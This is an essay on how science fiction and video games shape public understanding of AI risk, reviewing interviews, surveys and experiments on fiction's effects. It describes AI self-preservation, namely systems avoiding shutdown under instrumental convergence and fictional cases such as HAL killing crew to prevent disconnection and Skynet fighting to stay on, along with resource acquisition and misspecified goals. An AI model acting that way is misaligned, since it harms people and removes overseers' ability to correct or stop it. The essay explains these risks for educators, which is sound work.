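# Using science fiction and video games to explain AI risk, and what fictional AI villains lead people to expect

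## What AI risk means and which stories people know

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause severe harm, up to human extinction, through misuse or by acting against human interests. When researchers, campaigners, journalists and teachers explain this risk to the public, many of their listeners already have a picture of it from films and games. They may think of Skynet, the military computer network in *The Terminator* (1984); HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968); or the Reapers, the machine fleet that wipes out civilizations in the video game series *Mass Effect*.

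Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, asked 60 university students in non-technical subjects in Budapest to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots. For many, the first image came from *Terminator*. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), a review of research on how people interact with computers, describes a 2017 study of 22 people at a Go match between humans and a machine. When asked about the term "AI", most of them talked about watching science-fiction movies, even though they had come to see a real program play. Both samples are small, and neither represents a national public. The Go study also predates ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022. Vicsek and Pinter found that students interviewed in 2024–25 relied on films less than those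 interviewed in 2021–22.

Thinking of a film can also give listeners something easy to rebut. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), an essay on the idea that machine intelligence might outrun human control, complains that critics often attack film plots instead of the scientific hypotheses, and that some even attribute those plots to authors who had distanced themselves from them. If scholars do this, a lay listener who finds time-traveling robots silly may well conclude that AI risk is silly too. Vicsek and Pinter also worry that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble science fiction, but they offer this as an implication of their interviews and did not test it. *The Terminator*, a review of the film in Reason magazine, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complaining that in the company's early days "every article about us used the same Terminator photo."

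So a communicator needs answers to two questions. Does fiction help to explain AI risk? And what have its villains already taught people?

### What the communicator is trying to explain

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. This is difficult because people leave much of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks a neighbor to keep an eye on the house wants the neighbor to take in the mail, report a burst pipe and not throw a party there, but doesn't have to say so because the neighbor shares enough background to fill it in. The makers of an AI system have to find a way to give it that background, and then check that the system acts on it.

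One way to fail is to set a misspecified goal, an objective that leads to results its author did not want when it is pursued as stated. Suppose the manager of a call center wants satisfied customers but pays staff by the number of calls they finish per hour. Staff will start hanging up on the callers with the hardest problems, even though they bear those callers no ill will and probably know what the manager would have preferred. Understanding what someone meant is different from pursuing it, so a more intelligent worker or machine does not automatically fix a bad target.

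Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and avoiding shutdown. One person wants to sail around the world and another wants to open a donkey sanctuary. Both will save money and both will look after their health, since a penniless or dead person neither sails nor keeps donkeys. Applied to machines, the argument runs in three steps:

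1. An AI system has some task that it plans toward over time.
2. For almost any such task, more resources make success likelier and being switched off makes it less likely.
3. A system good enough at planning therefore has a reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.

The argument applies only to systems that plan toward goals, which a pocket calculator does not, and it describes a tendency that designers might be able to counteract. It doesn't assume that the AI feels anger or fear, and people who grew up watching films about AI may find that the hardest part to grasp.

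The obstacle is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human motives, feelings or form to something that may lack them. When a driver says that the car doesn't want to start, the habit is harmless, because the driver still calls a mechanic. But the vocabulary of AI encourages the habit. *Position* (2024), a paper on exaggerated claims about artificial general intelligence, points out that specialists share an understanding of words such as "intelligence" and "learning", while laypeople take them to mean something bigger and more human.

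Films also tend to give AI a human body. *Position* cites a 2021 study by Saffari and colleagues of the 134 highest-rated science-fiction films on IMDb. Of the 108 AI robots in the study, 74 had a humanoid shape, and 68 of those were intelligent enough to interact at an almost human level. Highly rated films are not necessarily the ones most people have seen. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which summarizes four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 experts, offers three explanations for why fictional AI so often looks human. People take humans to be the most intelligent animals, so they picture any other intelligence as human. Storytellers often cast machines as servants or workers and portray them as metal versions of the people who used to do the job. Film also needs bodies on screen, and the robots in the television series *Westworld*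 are easy to identify with because human actors play them. None of these explanations is a reason to expect real AI systems to look or feel human.

All these stories feature a rogue AI, which is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, whatever its reason. A computer that hates its makers is rogue, and so is one that follows a badly written instruction after everyone has lost the ability to stop it. At a Royal Society workshop, a researcher presented an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, and control, or the loss of it, kept recurring in the films about AI. Screenwriters and alignment researchers therefore worry about much the same event but disagree about its cause.

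### Why fictional AIs turn on people

The oldest motive in the robot story is resentment of servitude. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* introduced the word "robot", and its robots are artificial workers of flesh and blood who rise up in a slave revolt and kill nearly everyone. Before the revolt, the robot Radius tells Helena, the factory manager's wife, "I won't work for you." He says that he doesn't want a master, and that he wants to be master over people. Dr. Gall, the scientist who gave Radius a better brain, has been making the newer robots more sensitive. When Helena wonders whether their hatred is also more like human beings, he replies, "That too is progress." The robots rebel because they have become partly human. Alignment researchers don't assume that an AI would have to become partly human to be dangerous, so the motive in *R.U.R.* differs greatly from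 what concerns them.

The rest of the play is closer to the definition of AI risk. In another English translation of Capek's *R.U.R.*, the robots' manifesto calls man a parasite and orders his extermination, but it also tells the robots to keep the factories, railways, mines and raw materials, and then return to work. Machines with quite different grievances, or none, would also have a use for those things, which is the idea behind instrumental convergence. Earlier in the same act, Helena reads in a newspaper that robot soldiers have killed over seven hundred thousand citizens, evidently on their commander's orders. That is misuse, the other half of the definition of AI risk, and it happens well before Radius and his comrades take over. Later writers kept the rebellion in particular, and the Royal Society traces that story from *R.U.R.* to *Terminator* and *Westworld*.

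SHODAN, the computer that runs a space station in the video game *System Shock* (1994), acts from malice and contempt. After a hacker removes her ethical constraints, she comes to believe she is a god, kills most of the crew, and taunts the player. Her character has little to do with alignment research, but the hacker's action is more relevant, because removing the safeguards from a powerful system is dangerous even if the system feels no pride.

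According to Reason's review, Skynet attacks because it perceives humanity as a threat, first with nuclear weapons and then with an army of robots. An Associated Press guide to AI films on WTOP's website says the attack is triggered when humans try to "pull the plug". People dispute whether that makes Skynet malicious or merely defensive, but its fight to stay switched on resembles the shutdown avoidance that instrumental convergence predicts. The resemblance is only partial, because Skynet becomes sentient before it attacks and instrumental convergence doesn't require sentience.

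HAL 9000 has conflicting orders. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, he must report information accurately but also hide the true purpose of the mission from two of the astronauts aboard. He reasons that if the crew were dead, there would be nobody left to lie to. The film leaves his motive more open, but there too he starts killing after learning that the astronauts may disconnect him, and he tells one of them that the mission is too important to put at risk. HAL's makers gave him instructions that he could not reconcile in any way they would have accepted, which alignment researchers would call a misspecified goal. He then treats his own disconnection as an obstacle to the task, which is instrumental convergence.

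The Intelligence, the ancient AI behind the Reapers in *Mass Effect*, carries out an order too literally. Its makers told it to preserve life, so it harvests whole civilizations and stores them in machine form. It is the clearest case of a misspecified goal of these five, because it always follows its instruction as it understands it.

Ranked by motive alone, the Intelligence and HAL come closest to what alignment researchers describe, Skynet comes part of the way, and SHODAN and Radius are far from it. This ranking does not match how human the characters look. SHODAN appears as a face on a screen and has no human body, yet she is as proud as a human tyrant. A communicator who removes the humanoid robots from a slide deck has addressed anthropomorphism of form but may have left anthropomorphism of motive unchanged.

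Some popular fiction also shows harm without a hostile motive. The Associated Press guide includes *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war because it cannot tell a game from real life. The Royal Society mentions E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, in which humanity depends on and worships a vast automatic system until it breaks down. Such stories are useful because they have no villain for the communicator to explain away.

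However, a story's content is a poor guide to what its audience takes from it. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* counts HAL, the machine in *2001*, among the "subtler and more rational AIs" that the public image of the robot uprising leaves out, but the Associated Press guide describes HAL as "maliciously eliminating the astronauts". A professional writer on cinema saw malice in a machine that kills for the sake of its mission, so a communicator should not assume that mentioning HAL will make people think of conflicting orders.

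### What people imagine, expect and understand

Fiction could affect both the futures people can imagine and the futures they think likely, and discussions of "the Terminator effect" tend to confuse the two. Vicsek and Pinter designed their interviews to separate them. They first asked each student to describe a good and a bad future, regardless of likelihood, and in a separate part of the conversation asked what the student thought would happen. The answers could differ sharply. One student said she had first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection did not believe things would go that way. A survey that recorded only her first association would have counted her as frightened.

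Other people treat the fiction as a forecast. According to Reason's review, Arnold Schwarzenegger, who played the Terminator, claimed that director James Cameron had "predicted the future" and that the scenario of self-aware machines taking over had become reality.

The third thing is understanding, meaning whether people can correctly explain how the harm would come about. A listener who understands can explain why a system without feelings might still resist being switched off, or how a system could do as it was told and cause a disaster. People can imagine a catastrophe vividly, or think one likely, without understanding this. Someone may be convinced that AI will destroy humanity but expect a machine that hates people, which has little to do with alignment, and a polite and helpful chatbot will then reassure them. Someone else may follow the argument from misspecified goals step by step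 and still think a catastrophe improbable.

The Royal Society warns that stories about AI can create false expectations and perceptions that are "hard to overturn". The two call for different responses. Arguments about likelihood may persuade a listener that Skynet is far-fetched, but they don't address the belief that an AI has to hate people before it can hurt them.

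## Finding out what an audience already expects from fiction

A communicator who knows that an audience has seen *The Terminator* still knows very little about what its members believe. Some may expect a robot uprising, some may find the idea ridiculous, and others may think it possible but see no reason to worry about it in their lifetimes. Each group needs a different explanation, so it helps to find out which of these views the audience holds.

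### What 60 students in Budapest imagined and expected

The most detailed evidence comes from the Budapest interviews. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 30 students between October 2021 and April 2022 and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The students were 19 to 23 years old, and the researchers excluded anyone who worked in IT because they wanted people without expert knowledge. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

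Even so, 50 of them mentioned it unprompted. Only eight said that it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had referred to it anyway. About a third used a famous title as shorthand. When the interviewer asked one student to imagine a distant negative future, she said, "Like the Matrix!" This shorthand saves time between two people who remember the same film, but it leaves out why she thinks the machines would bring about that future, which is what a communicator most needs to know.

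The students found disasters much easier to describe than good outcomes. They gave their bad futures plots, with an uprising, a machine dictatorship or a world that no longer needed people. Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and general, such as better healthcare and education, or slight improvements on things they already knew, such as robot vacuum cleaners and voice-controlled homes. The only hopeful fictional examples that came up were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. More than half of the students said the negative future was easier to talk about, and Vicsek and Pinter suspect that some who said the opposite were trying to be optimistic.

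They call this asymmetry the AI futures imagination gap and attribute it to a shortage of positive stories. One student similarly said that a future in which everyone is happy has less potential for drama. That is plausible, but people may simply find disasters easier to describe, whatever the subject. The researchers did not ask the same students about the future of, say, medicine or farming, so we can't tell from the interviews which explanation is right. Either way, an audience like this one can easily picture a catastrophe, but probably needs more help to see what would cause one and what a good outcome would look like.

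Students who could picture a catastrophe did not necessarily expect one. Six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Most of the others thought that the films contained some truth but exaggerated it to make a better story. They rejected the plots but kept the underlying worries, such as losing control or depending too much on machines. A few found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. Mentioning another grim film to people like this could backfire.

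Many students also engaged in temporal distancing, which means accepting that a danger is possible but placing it too far ahead to require action now. They typically put the darkest scenarios 100 to 200 years away. The interviewers had asked for visions of the next 50 to 100 years, which may have pushed the dates outward, although the students went well beyond that range. Speakers can easily miss temporal distancing, because a listener who thinks this way may agree with everything they say about AI risk and still do nothing about it.

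Vicsek and Pinter worry that vivid but remote uprisings distract people from nearer problems such as biased algorithms, job losses and misinformation. People who worry mainly about human extinction have a different reason for concern, because the students could describe the uprising in detail but didn't treat it as a reason to act either. If that is typical, films about AI do little to get people to act on extinction risk or the nearer problems.

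Vicsek and Pinter's sample was small, young, educated and urban, so it may not be typical. They note that such people may fear AI less than others do. They found references to Western popular culture in the answers but none to specifically Hungarian science fiction, which is some reason to expect similar answers elsewhere in Europe.

### What surveys of science fiction viewers show

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to recurring media portrayals shifts what people believe about reality. Early researchers measured how much television people watched overall. Later ones looked at particular genres, since science fiction viewers see many more robots than viewers of cookery programs. Researchers test the theory by comparing heavy and light viewers of similar age, education and politics to see whether the heavy viewers' beliefs are closer to what appears on screen. If the theory is right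 and most fictional AIs are villains, heavy viewers of science fiction should be more hostile to AI than light viewers.

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest survey covered here that tested whether science fiction viewers differ from other people in their support for AI. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and reached 1,205 of them again that autumn. The survey asked how far people supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI altogether, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly in favor). People who watched a lot of science fiction had about the same scores as everyone else in March, and viewing did not predict how the scores changed by autumn.

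Later papers have cited this study as evidence that science fiction viewing goes with support for AI. That overstates the result, because viewing mattered only in combination with other habits:

- Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans had a predicted score of 2.89 and non-viewers 2.30. Among people who hardly followed such news, the scores were 2.40 and 2.33.
- Among science fiction fans, those who regularly talked about technology with family, friends or co-workers had a predicted score of 1.77, and those who hardly did so had 2.65. Among non-viewers, talking made little difference.

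Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favorable to AI at the time, helped fans dismiss the menacing machines, while conversations tended to be about the most dramatic ones. This is a guess, because they did not record what people talked about or which films they watched. The effects were also small, since adding the interactions between viewing, news and conversation explained less than one percentage point more of the differences between people. A communicator will therefore learn very little from asking only "How much science fiction do you watch?"

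The same survey asked an open question about what first came to mind when people thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and only 35 of the 1,936 named the Terminator or Skynet. Almost half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". In the Budapest interviews, five in six students mentioned science fiction, but they talked for up to an hour and had to describe a disaster, while the survey respondents typed only a few words. People can readily draw on fiction even when it isn't the first thing they think of. Respondents who did mention a fictional AI were no more opposed to AI than the rest.

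People who watch more science fiction are often more supportive of technologies other than AI. An online survey of 1,015 US adults in February 2024 asked about mind uploading (copying a human consciousness into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet habitable), neither of which exists yet. People who watched more science fiction were more in favor of both. They were also more likely to think that someone would develop terraforming, partly because they felt more absorbed in the stories (narrative transportation). The overall link between watching science fiction and expecting mind uploading was not statistically significant. The survey is only indirect evidence about AI. Other researchers have found that science fiction viewers are more supportive of therapeutic cloning, gene editing and robotic space probes, but Young and Carpenter found that they had more reservations about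 robotics.

People who watch frightening stories about a technology may want more of it, perhaps because even these stories show the technology working. *Black Mirror* episodes in which uploaded minds are enslaved or tortured still show that minds can be uploaded. Kirby, who studies science in film, argues that frightening portrayals can create enthusiasm for a technology, and that the horror film *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) did so for virtual reality. Science fiction also includes friendly machines. Brewer and colleagues, citing Nader and colleagues among others, mention Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, and Jarvis, the helpful AI in the Marvel films, and suggest that the menacing and benign portrayals may cancel each other out.

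For *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) first interviewed 13 students about social robots (robots that interact with people). Nine referred to robot films, and seven mentioned fears of robots rising against humans. They then surveyed 433 people online, showed them a list of 16 films and series, and asked which of 25 robot characters they remembered and how negatively they saw each one. People who remembered more of the villains, such as HAL and the Terminators, were more likely to expect robots to break free and threaten humanity (β = 0.28, meaning that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of villains remembered went with an increase of 0.28 standard deviations in this expectation). However, villains, heroes, news reports about robots and contact with real robots together explained only about 5% of the variation in that expectation.

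Remembering villains had no significant link to general anxiety about humanoid robots. Enthusiasm for technology was the main predictor, and it went with less anxiety. A person can apparently expect a Hollywood-style rebellion and still be quite relaxed about having a robot at home, so an audience's comfort with today's products doesn't rule out an influence from films.

These results are tentative. Horstmann and Krämer's original statistical model of people's fears did not fit the data, so they used simpler analyses instead. About 71% of the respondents were women, and most were young and well educated. Everyone got the questionnaires in the same order, so the questions about fictional robots may have reminded people of villains before they reported their fears.

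Audiences also differ between countries. Kelley, Yang and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021). Overall, 40% said they had learned about AI from films or TV shows, 42% from TV reports and 45% from social media. One American wrote that in fiction "It ALWAYS ends badly". About 30% of people in Australia, Canada, the US and France expressed worry when asked what feelings AI brought to mind, compared with 14% in South Korea and 9% in India. The online panels were less representative in India, Brazil and Nigeria, and people on Indian panels are known to give agreeable answers, so the true gap may be smaller. It is still large enough that a speaker shouldn't assume an approach that worked in Canada will work in India.

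Kelley and colleagues also mention a UK survey in which Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented people with eight common narratives about AI. A strong majority of the narratives caused more concern than excitement. This finding is about how people reacted to the narratives, not whether they expected them to come true.

All of the surveys about AI and robots described here predate ChatGPT. They are useful for deciding what to ask an audience, but their percentages are not a reliable guide to what an audience thinks today.

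### Why the correlations do not show cause

If a survey finds that science fiction fans like AI more than other people do, the films may have persuaded them, or people who already like technology may choose to watch films about it. Horstmann and Krämer's data fit the second explanation, since people who were keener on technology knew more about real and fictional robots and also expected more from them. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as age or education.

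The causation could also run the other way. Someone who is already afraid of robots may pay more attention to the villains and remember them better, and Horstmann and Krämer measured how many villains people remembered.

Brewer and colleagues' second round of questions helps somewhat, because they measured viewing first and then changes in attitude. But people weren't randomly assigned what to watch, so viewers and non-viewers may have differed in other ways. Six months is also a short time to look for cultivation, which is supposed to work over years. Any effect of watching *The Terminator* in 1984 would have had 36 years to develop before the survey began.

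Comparing viewers with non-viewers can also hide a real effect, because almost everyone has come across these stories. In a 2016 CBS News survey that Kelley and colleagues cite, only 19% of respondents had seen none of the several AI films listed. Even people who avoid the genre pick up its plots. One student in Budapest said she didn't watch science fiction but knew about AI takeovers from other people and internet jokes. If the "unexposed" group knows the plot of *The Terminator*, a survey could find no difference between the groups even though fiction has influenced both.

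*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of English-language research, concludes that science fiction's effect on laypeople is complex and depends strongly on context. It would therefore be wrong to say simply that science fiction makes people afraid of AI, or that it has no effect on them. The review also discusses Jenny Kitzinger's criticism of the "sci-fi alibi", her term for scientists blaming science fiction for the public's fears, which she argues gives them an excuse to dismiss those fears without debate. A communicator can easily do the same. If a woman in the audience says she is worried about losing control of AI, and the speaker tells her she has watched too many films, he has guessed at the source of her worry without answering it.

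### Chatbots as a rival source of expectations

Her worry may well come from using AI. In Kelley and colleagues' 2019 survey, only 13% of people said they had learned about AI by using products that contained it. In Vicsek and Pinter's first round of interviews, several students said they had used only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They also relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions.

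Some students thought that if a chatbot could already talk so fluently, the films might have been partly right. Others said that using one had shown them how exaggerated the films were. The second round of interviews also involved different students, who had lived through about three more years of news about AI, so the interviews do not show what effect using a chatbot had by itself.

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 220 participants in April 2023, when many people had little or no experience with chatbots. Participants who had a short conversation with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 were less afraid of the chatbot, enjoyed it more and had a more realistic view of its abilities than those who did not. They were also less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine.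 But the conversation did not reduce their fear of AI in more abstract or speculative areas, or change their hopes for what AI could do for society.

Most listeners consider an AI that resists its makers extremely speculative, so this evidence suggests that a live demonstration of a helpful chatbot is unlikely to change what they expect from such a system. But the evidence concerns one short conversation with a model that is now very old, and months of daily use could have a larger effect.

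People who use AI more aren't necessarily less concerned about it, though. According to Boing Boing's *Americans increasingly hate AI, but love chatting with it*, Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society. Among adults under 30, who used the tools most, 48% did. Perhaps heavy users see more of the problems, or young people have other reasons to be pessimistic, such as the job market. A survey taken at one point in time can't be used to determine which explanation is right, and the same limitation applies to surveys about films.

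Films may also affect how people experience chatbots. Scientific American reports that researchers Nina Beguš and Pataranutaporn worry that assumptions from films such as *Her* and *Ex Machina* will shape how people interact with AI. Someone who says "I judge AI by what I've used, not by movies" may still interpret a chatbot's answers with a film character in mind.

### Baseline questions

Asking an audience a few questions before a talk, lesson or campaign can replace a lot of guesswork. It is best to start with open questions and mention film titles last, so that reminders of their villains don't influence the other answers.

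1. **"What comes to mind first when you think about AI?"** If people name a film, they have a reference the speaker can use or will have to work around. It doesn't mean that they oppose AI, so there is no need to start with a rebuttal. If they name a chatbot, that is probably the better place to begin.

2. **"Describe a very bad future with AI, and then a very good one, however unlikely."** A detailed disaster and a vague good future suggest an imagination gap. More pictures of ruined cities will add little, and the time is better spent on causes.

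3. **"Which parts of that do you think will happen, and roughly when?"** People who answer "never" need an argument about likelihood. People who answer "in 150 years" have already accepted the possibility, and what they need is a reason to think that the timing could be different or that preparation has to start early. For people who answer "soon", neither argument is the priority, and the speaker can move on to how the harm would come about.

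4. **"Why would an AI do that?"** This is the question that surveys of hope and fear leave out. If the answer is hatred, revenge or a wish for freedom, the speaker should first explain how a system could cause harm without any of them. If the answer is that someone would order it to, the listener already understands misuse and may only be missing the other half of AI risk. If the answer is that it was doing what it was told, the listener is close to the idea of a misspecified goal and can probably go straight on to why such a system might avoid being switched off.

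5. **"Which AI tools do you use, and have they changed your mind about any of this?"** Some people will say that their chatbot is polite and helpful, so they aren't worried. They need to hear why good manners are weak evidence about what a more capable system would do. Others will describe something that went wrong, and their own example is likely to hold their attention better than a film would.

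6. **"Which AI characters from films or games do you remember, and what did they want?"** The second half matters more. If most people remember that HAL had conflicting orders, he can help to explain alignment. If they remember him as a murderous computer, the speaker will have to correct the story before using it, and a plain example from a call center may be quicker.

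## What experiments show about fiction changing attitudes to technology

Experiments can give stronger evidence than surveys about whether films change what people believe. Researchers randomly choose who watches a film, so people who already fear robots or love gadgets should be split roughly equally between viewers and non-viewers. If the two groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the film is the likely reason.

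Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether stories about health and prejudice change attitudes, but there is much less evidence on AI. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, note that scholars have identified the kinds of stories people tell about intelligent machines but know relatively little about whether those stories influence the public. A communicator therefore has to rely mostly on experiments about other subjects, along with a few on robots and autonomous weapons.

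### How a story gets past people's objections

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, and psychologists think it makes people easier to persuade. Suppose a health service wants more people to go for cancer screening. It could hand out a leaflet with five good reasons, but some readers will answer back in their heads: the test is unpleasant, I feel fine, and who are they to tell me what to do? It could instead show a television drama about a woman who keeps putting the test off. The theory says that the drama works as follows:

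1. **Attention.** Viewers follow the plot and think less about their surroundings, including the fact that somebody is trying to persuade them.
2. **Emotion.** They picture the scenes vividly and start to worry about the woman.
3. **Less counterarguing.** They don't object to an argument they haven't noticed, and picking holes in the drama would spoil their enjoyment of it.
4. **Changed belief.** They come away thinking that it is dangerous to put off a screening.

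Fiction may also change attitudes through its characters. Viewers who feel close to a character may trust her and accept claims from her that they would reject from a leaflet.

*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined experiments that compared stories with non-narrative messages. Its results support the idea that stories are more persuasive in the short term partly because people become more absorbed in them. Researchers can assign people to watch a film but can't control how absorbed they become, and people who already agree with the film may become absorbed more easily. The evidence that absorption causes persuasion is therefore weaker than the evidence that stories have an effect at all.

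The third step has a drawback for someone explaining AI risk, because viewers who stop arguing with a film also stop checking its reasoning. That may be acceptable if the aim is to get them to a screening, but less so if they are meant to understand why a system without feelings might resist being switched off. They need to follow that argument to use it later.

Science fiction may also be less persuasive than other fiction. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments in which people read stories containing true and false claims, then used both kinds in their answers to a general knowledge quiz. When Rapp and colleagues put the claims in a fantastic setting, readers still used them, but less often than when the setting was ordinary. Perhaps people find it easier to keep a fantastic story separate from the real world.

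### How large the average effect is

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled randomized experiments with films, television, radio dramas and podcasts from 2009 to 2020. Its main analysis used 63 comparisons between people who got a story and people who got nothing or an unrelated program. It expressed effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary, so studies that used different questionnaires can be combined.

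The last column of this table converts each effect into the percentage of non-viewers the average viewer would outscore, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. If a story had no effect, this figure would be 50%.

| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) | Non-viewers whom the average viewer outscores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 61% |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 62% |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 62% |
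| Behavior | 0.21 | 58% |

On the same assumption, if half of non-viewers agree with a statement, an effect of 0.28 would raise agreement among viewers to about 61%. If only 10% of non-viewers agree, it would raise agreement to about 16%. That is a large change for an evening's entertainment, and would be a very good result for a campaign that reached millions of people. But most viewers would not change their answer, and a speaker addressing 30 people might not notice any difference.

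A story about AI would probably have a smaller effect, for several reasons. Of the 63 comparisons, 28 measured health outcomes and 22 measured prejudice against groups such as migrants or people with HIV. Stories reduced prejudice more than they changed other outcomes, perhaps because they help people see the world from someone else's position. It isn't obvious how that would help explain a misspecified goal. Effects also tended to be larger in laboratory and online experiments than in everyday settings, where people can look at their phones or leave.

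Rahmani and colleagues also looked at priorities, meaning how important people think an issue is. The effect appeared positive but was not statistically significant, and few studies had measured it. The lack of clear evidence is unfortunate for anyone trying to convince people that a risk they see as far in the future matters now.

Earlier estimates vary. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) found correlations of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that fit it, and 0.19 for attitudes. These correspond to roughly 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations, slightly more than Rahmani and colleagues found. Braddock and Dillard got mixed results on whether it matters that a story is fictional. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which covers 25 studies, reports a correlation of only 0.063, or about 0.13 standard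 deviations. In those studies, audio and video stories had a significant effect and printed ones did not.

The two main reviews disagree about whether a story has more effect than a clear explanation. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons between stories and non-narrative messages with equivalent content. The stories did slightly better on average, but the difference was not significant for any outcome. Oschatz and Marker, who also had 14 studies, found that stories had a stronger effect on attitudes and intentions. Their review included printed stories and only covered studies with a later follow-up, which may explain some of the disagreement. Neither review has enough studies to settle the question.

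They do agree about beliefs, for which neither found a significant advantage for stories. So if a speaker has an attentive audience and wants them to learn how a badly specified goal causes harm, a story has no proven advantage over a good explanation. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. Far more people will choose to watch a thriller than a lecture on alignment, and an experiment that assigns people to one or the other can't measure that difference.

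### "Killer robots" and autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners who want a treaty against them call them "killer robots", and opponents of the campaign complain that this frightens the public with images from films. Both sides assume the name affects public opinion.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results on the political science site Good Authority. They varied whether the questions referred to "killer robots" or to autonomous weapons. They also gave people a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half of the sample got this list before the questions about weapons, to remind them of the films, and half afterwards.

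Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and the difference was larger when they got the list of films first.

Only part of this evidence is experimental. Young and Carpenter randomly assigned the label and the order of the questions, so they can attribute any difference to those changes. They didn't randomly assign how much science fiction people had watched over the years, so the fans' greater opposition is only a correlation.

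The evidence for the stronger reaction among reminded fans falls somewhere in between. The reminder was assigned at random, but the result depends on comparing a small part of the sample with the rest, and such findings often turn out to be flukes. One problem is the small number of fans. If a tenth of the sample were heavy viewers, there would be about 50 fans with the reminder and 50 without. If about half of them opposed the weapons, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 20 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the whole sample.

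Another problem is that a researcher who tests many subgroups may find an effect in one by chance. If a reminder has no effect on anyone, testing it in 20 unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% threshold still gives a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. Young and Carpenter had a good reason to look at science fiction fans, so their result is more credible than one found by searching through arbitrary subgroups. But it needs to be replicated with more fans before communicators rely on it.

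The lack of an overall effect is also inconclusive. With 500 people in each group, a survey can easily miss a shift of two or three percentage points. The label could frighten some people and make others take the subject less seriously, so that the effects cancel out. Having people spend a few seconds reading a list of film titles can show whether a reminder changes their answers, but not how watching the films affected them years ago.

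Carpenter reported a similar test on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. She asked 1,000 Americans about letting machines make targeting decisions, using military jargon for half of them and the words "lethal robots" for the other half. A second question used either "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Nearly 40% of respondents strongly opposed such weapons, and Carpenter concluded that people fear the weapons because of what they do, not what campaigners call them. The two reports may use the same survey, so it is safer to count them as one finding.

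Her explanation is plausible. Once someone has read that a machine will decide whom to kill, a more dramatic name may have little further effect. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that in other US experiments, support for the weapons depended on context. People may pay more attention to what a machine is doing, and to whom, than to its name.

Obozintsev's Delaware thesis on AI as a whole had similar results. It tested different ways of presenting AI, including a comparison to Pandora's box. The framing had some effect on positive emotions but no other discernible effect on people's feelings, perceptions or opinions. Yet participants' written answers suggested that killer robots from entertainment were part of how they understood AI. As in the Budapest interviews, people readily thought of these images, but their opinions didn't simply follow from them.

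### A friendly robot on film

Unlike Young and Carpenter, Appel and colleagues had people watch a whole film. They randomly assigned 56 participants (average age 21) to one of two science fiction films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an aging jewel thief with mild dementia becomes friends with the robot that looks after him. In the control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has nothing to do with robots, journalists interview a man who claims to have built a time machine. The films were about the same length and had the same IMDb rating, and participants found them equally absorbing.

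The researchers then asked people how clear an idea they had of robots that help the elderly. Those who had seen *Robot and Frank* scored a point higher on a five-point scale, but they were not significantly more willing to use such a robot. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the film could have made people somewhat more willing or slightly less willing.

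Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. The film gave people a clearer idea of the robots. People with a clearer idea felt the robots fitted their own values better, and those people were more willing to use one. The indirect effect was statistically significant, but only the first link was tested by random assignment. People who like robots may answer all the later questions favorably, whatever they watched.

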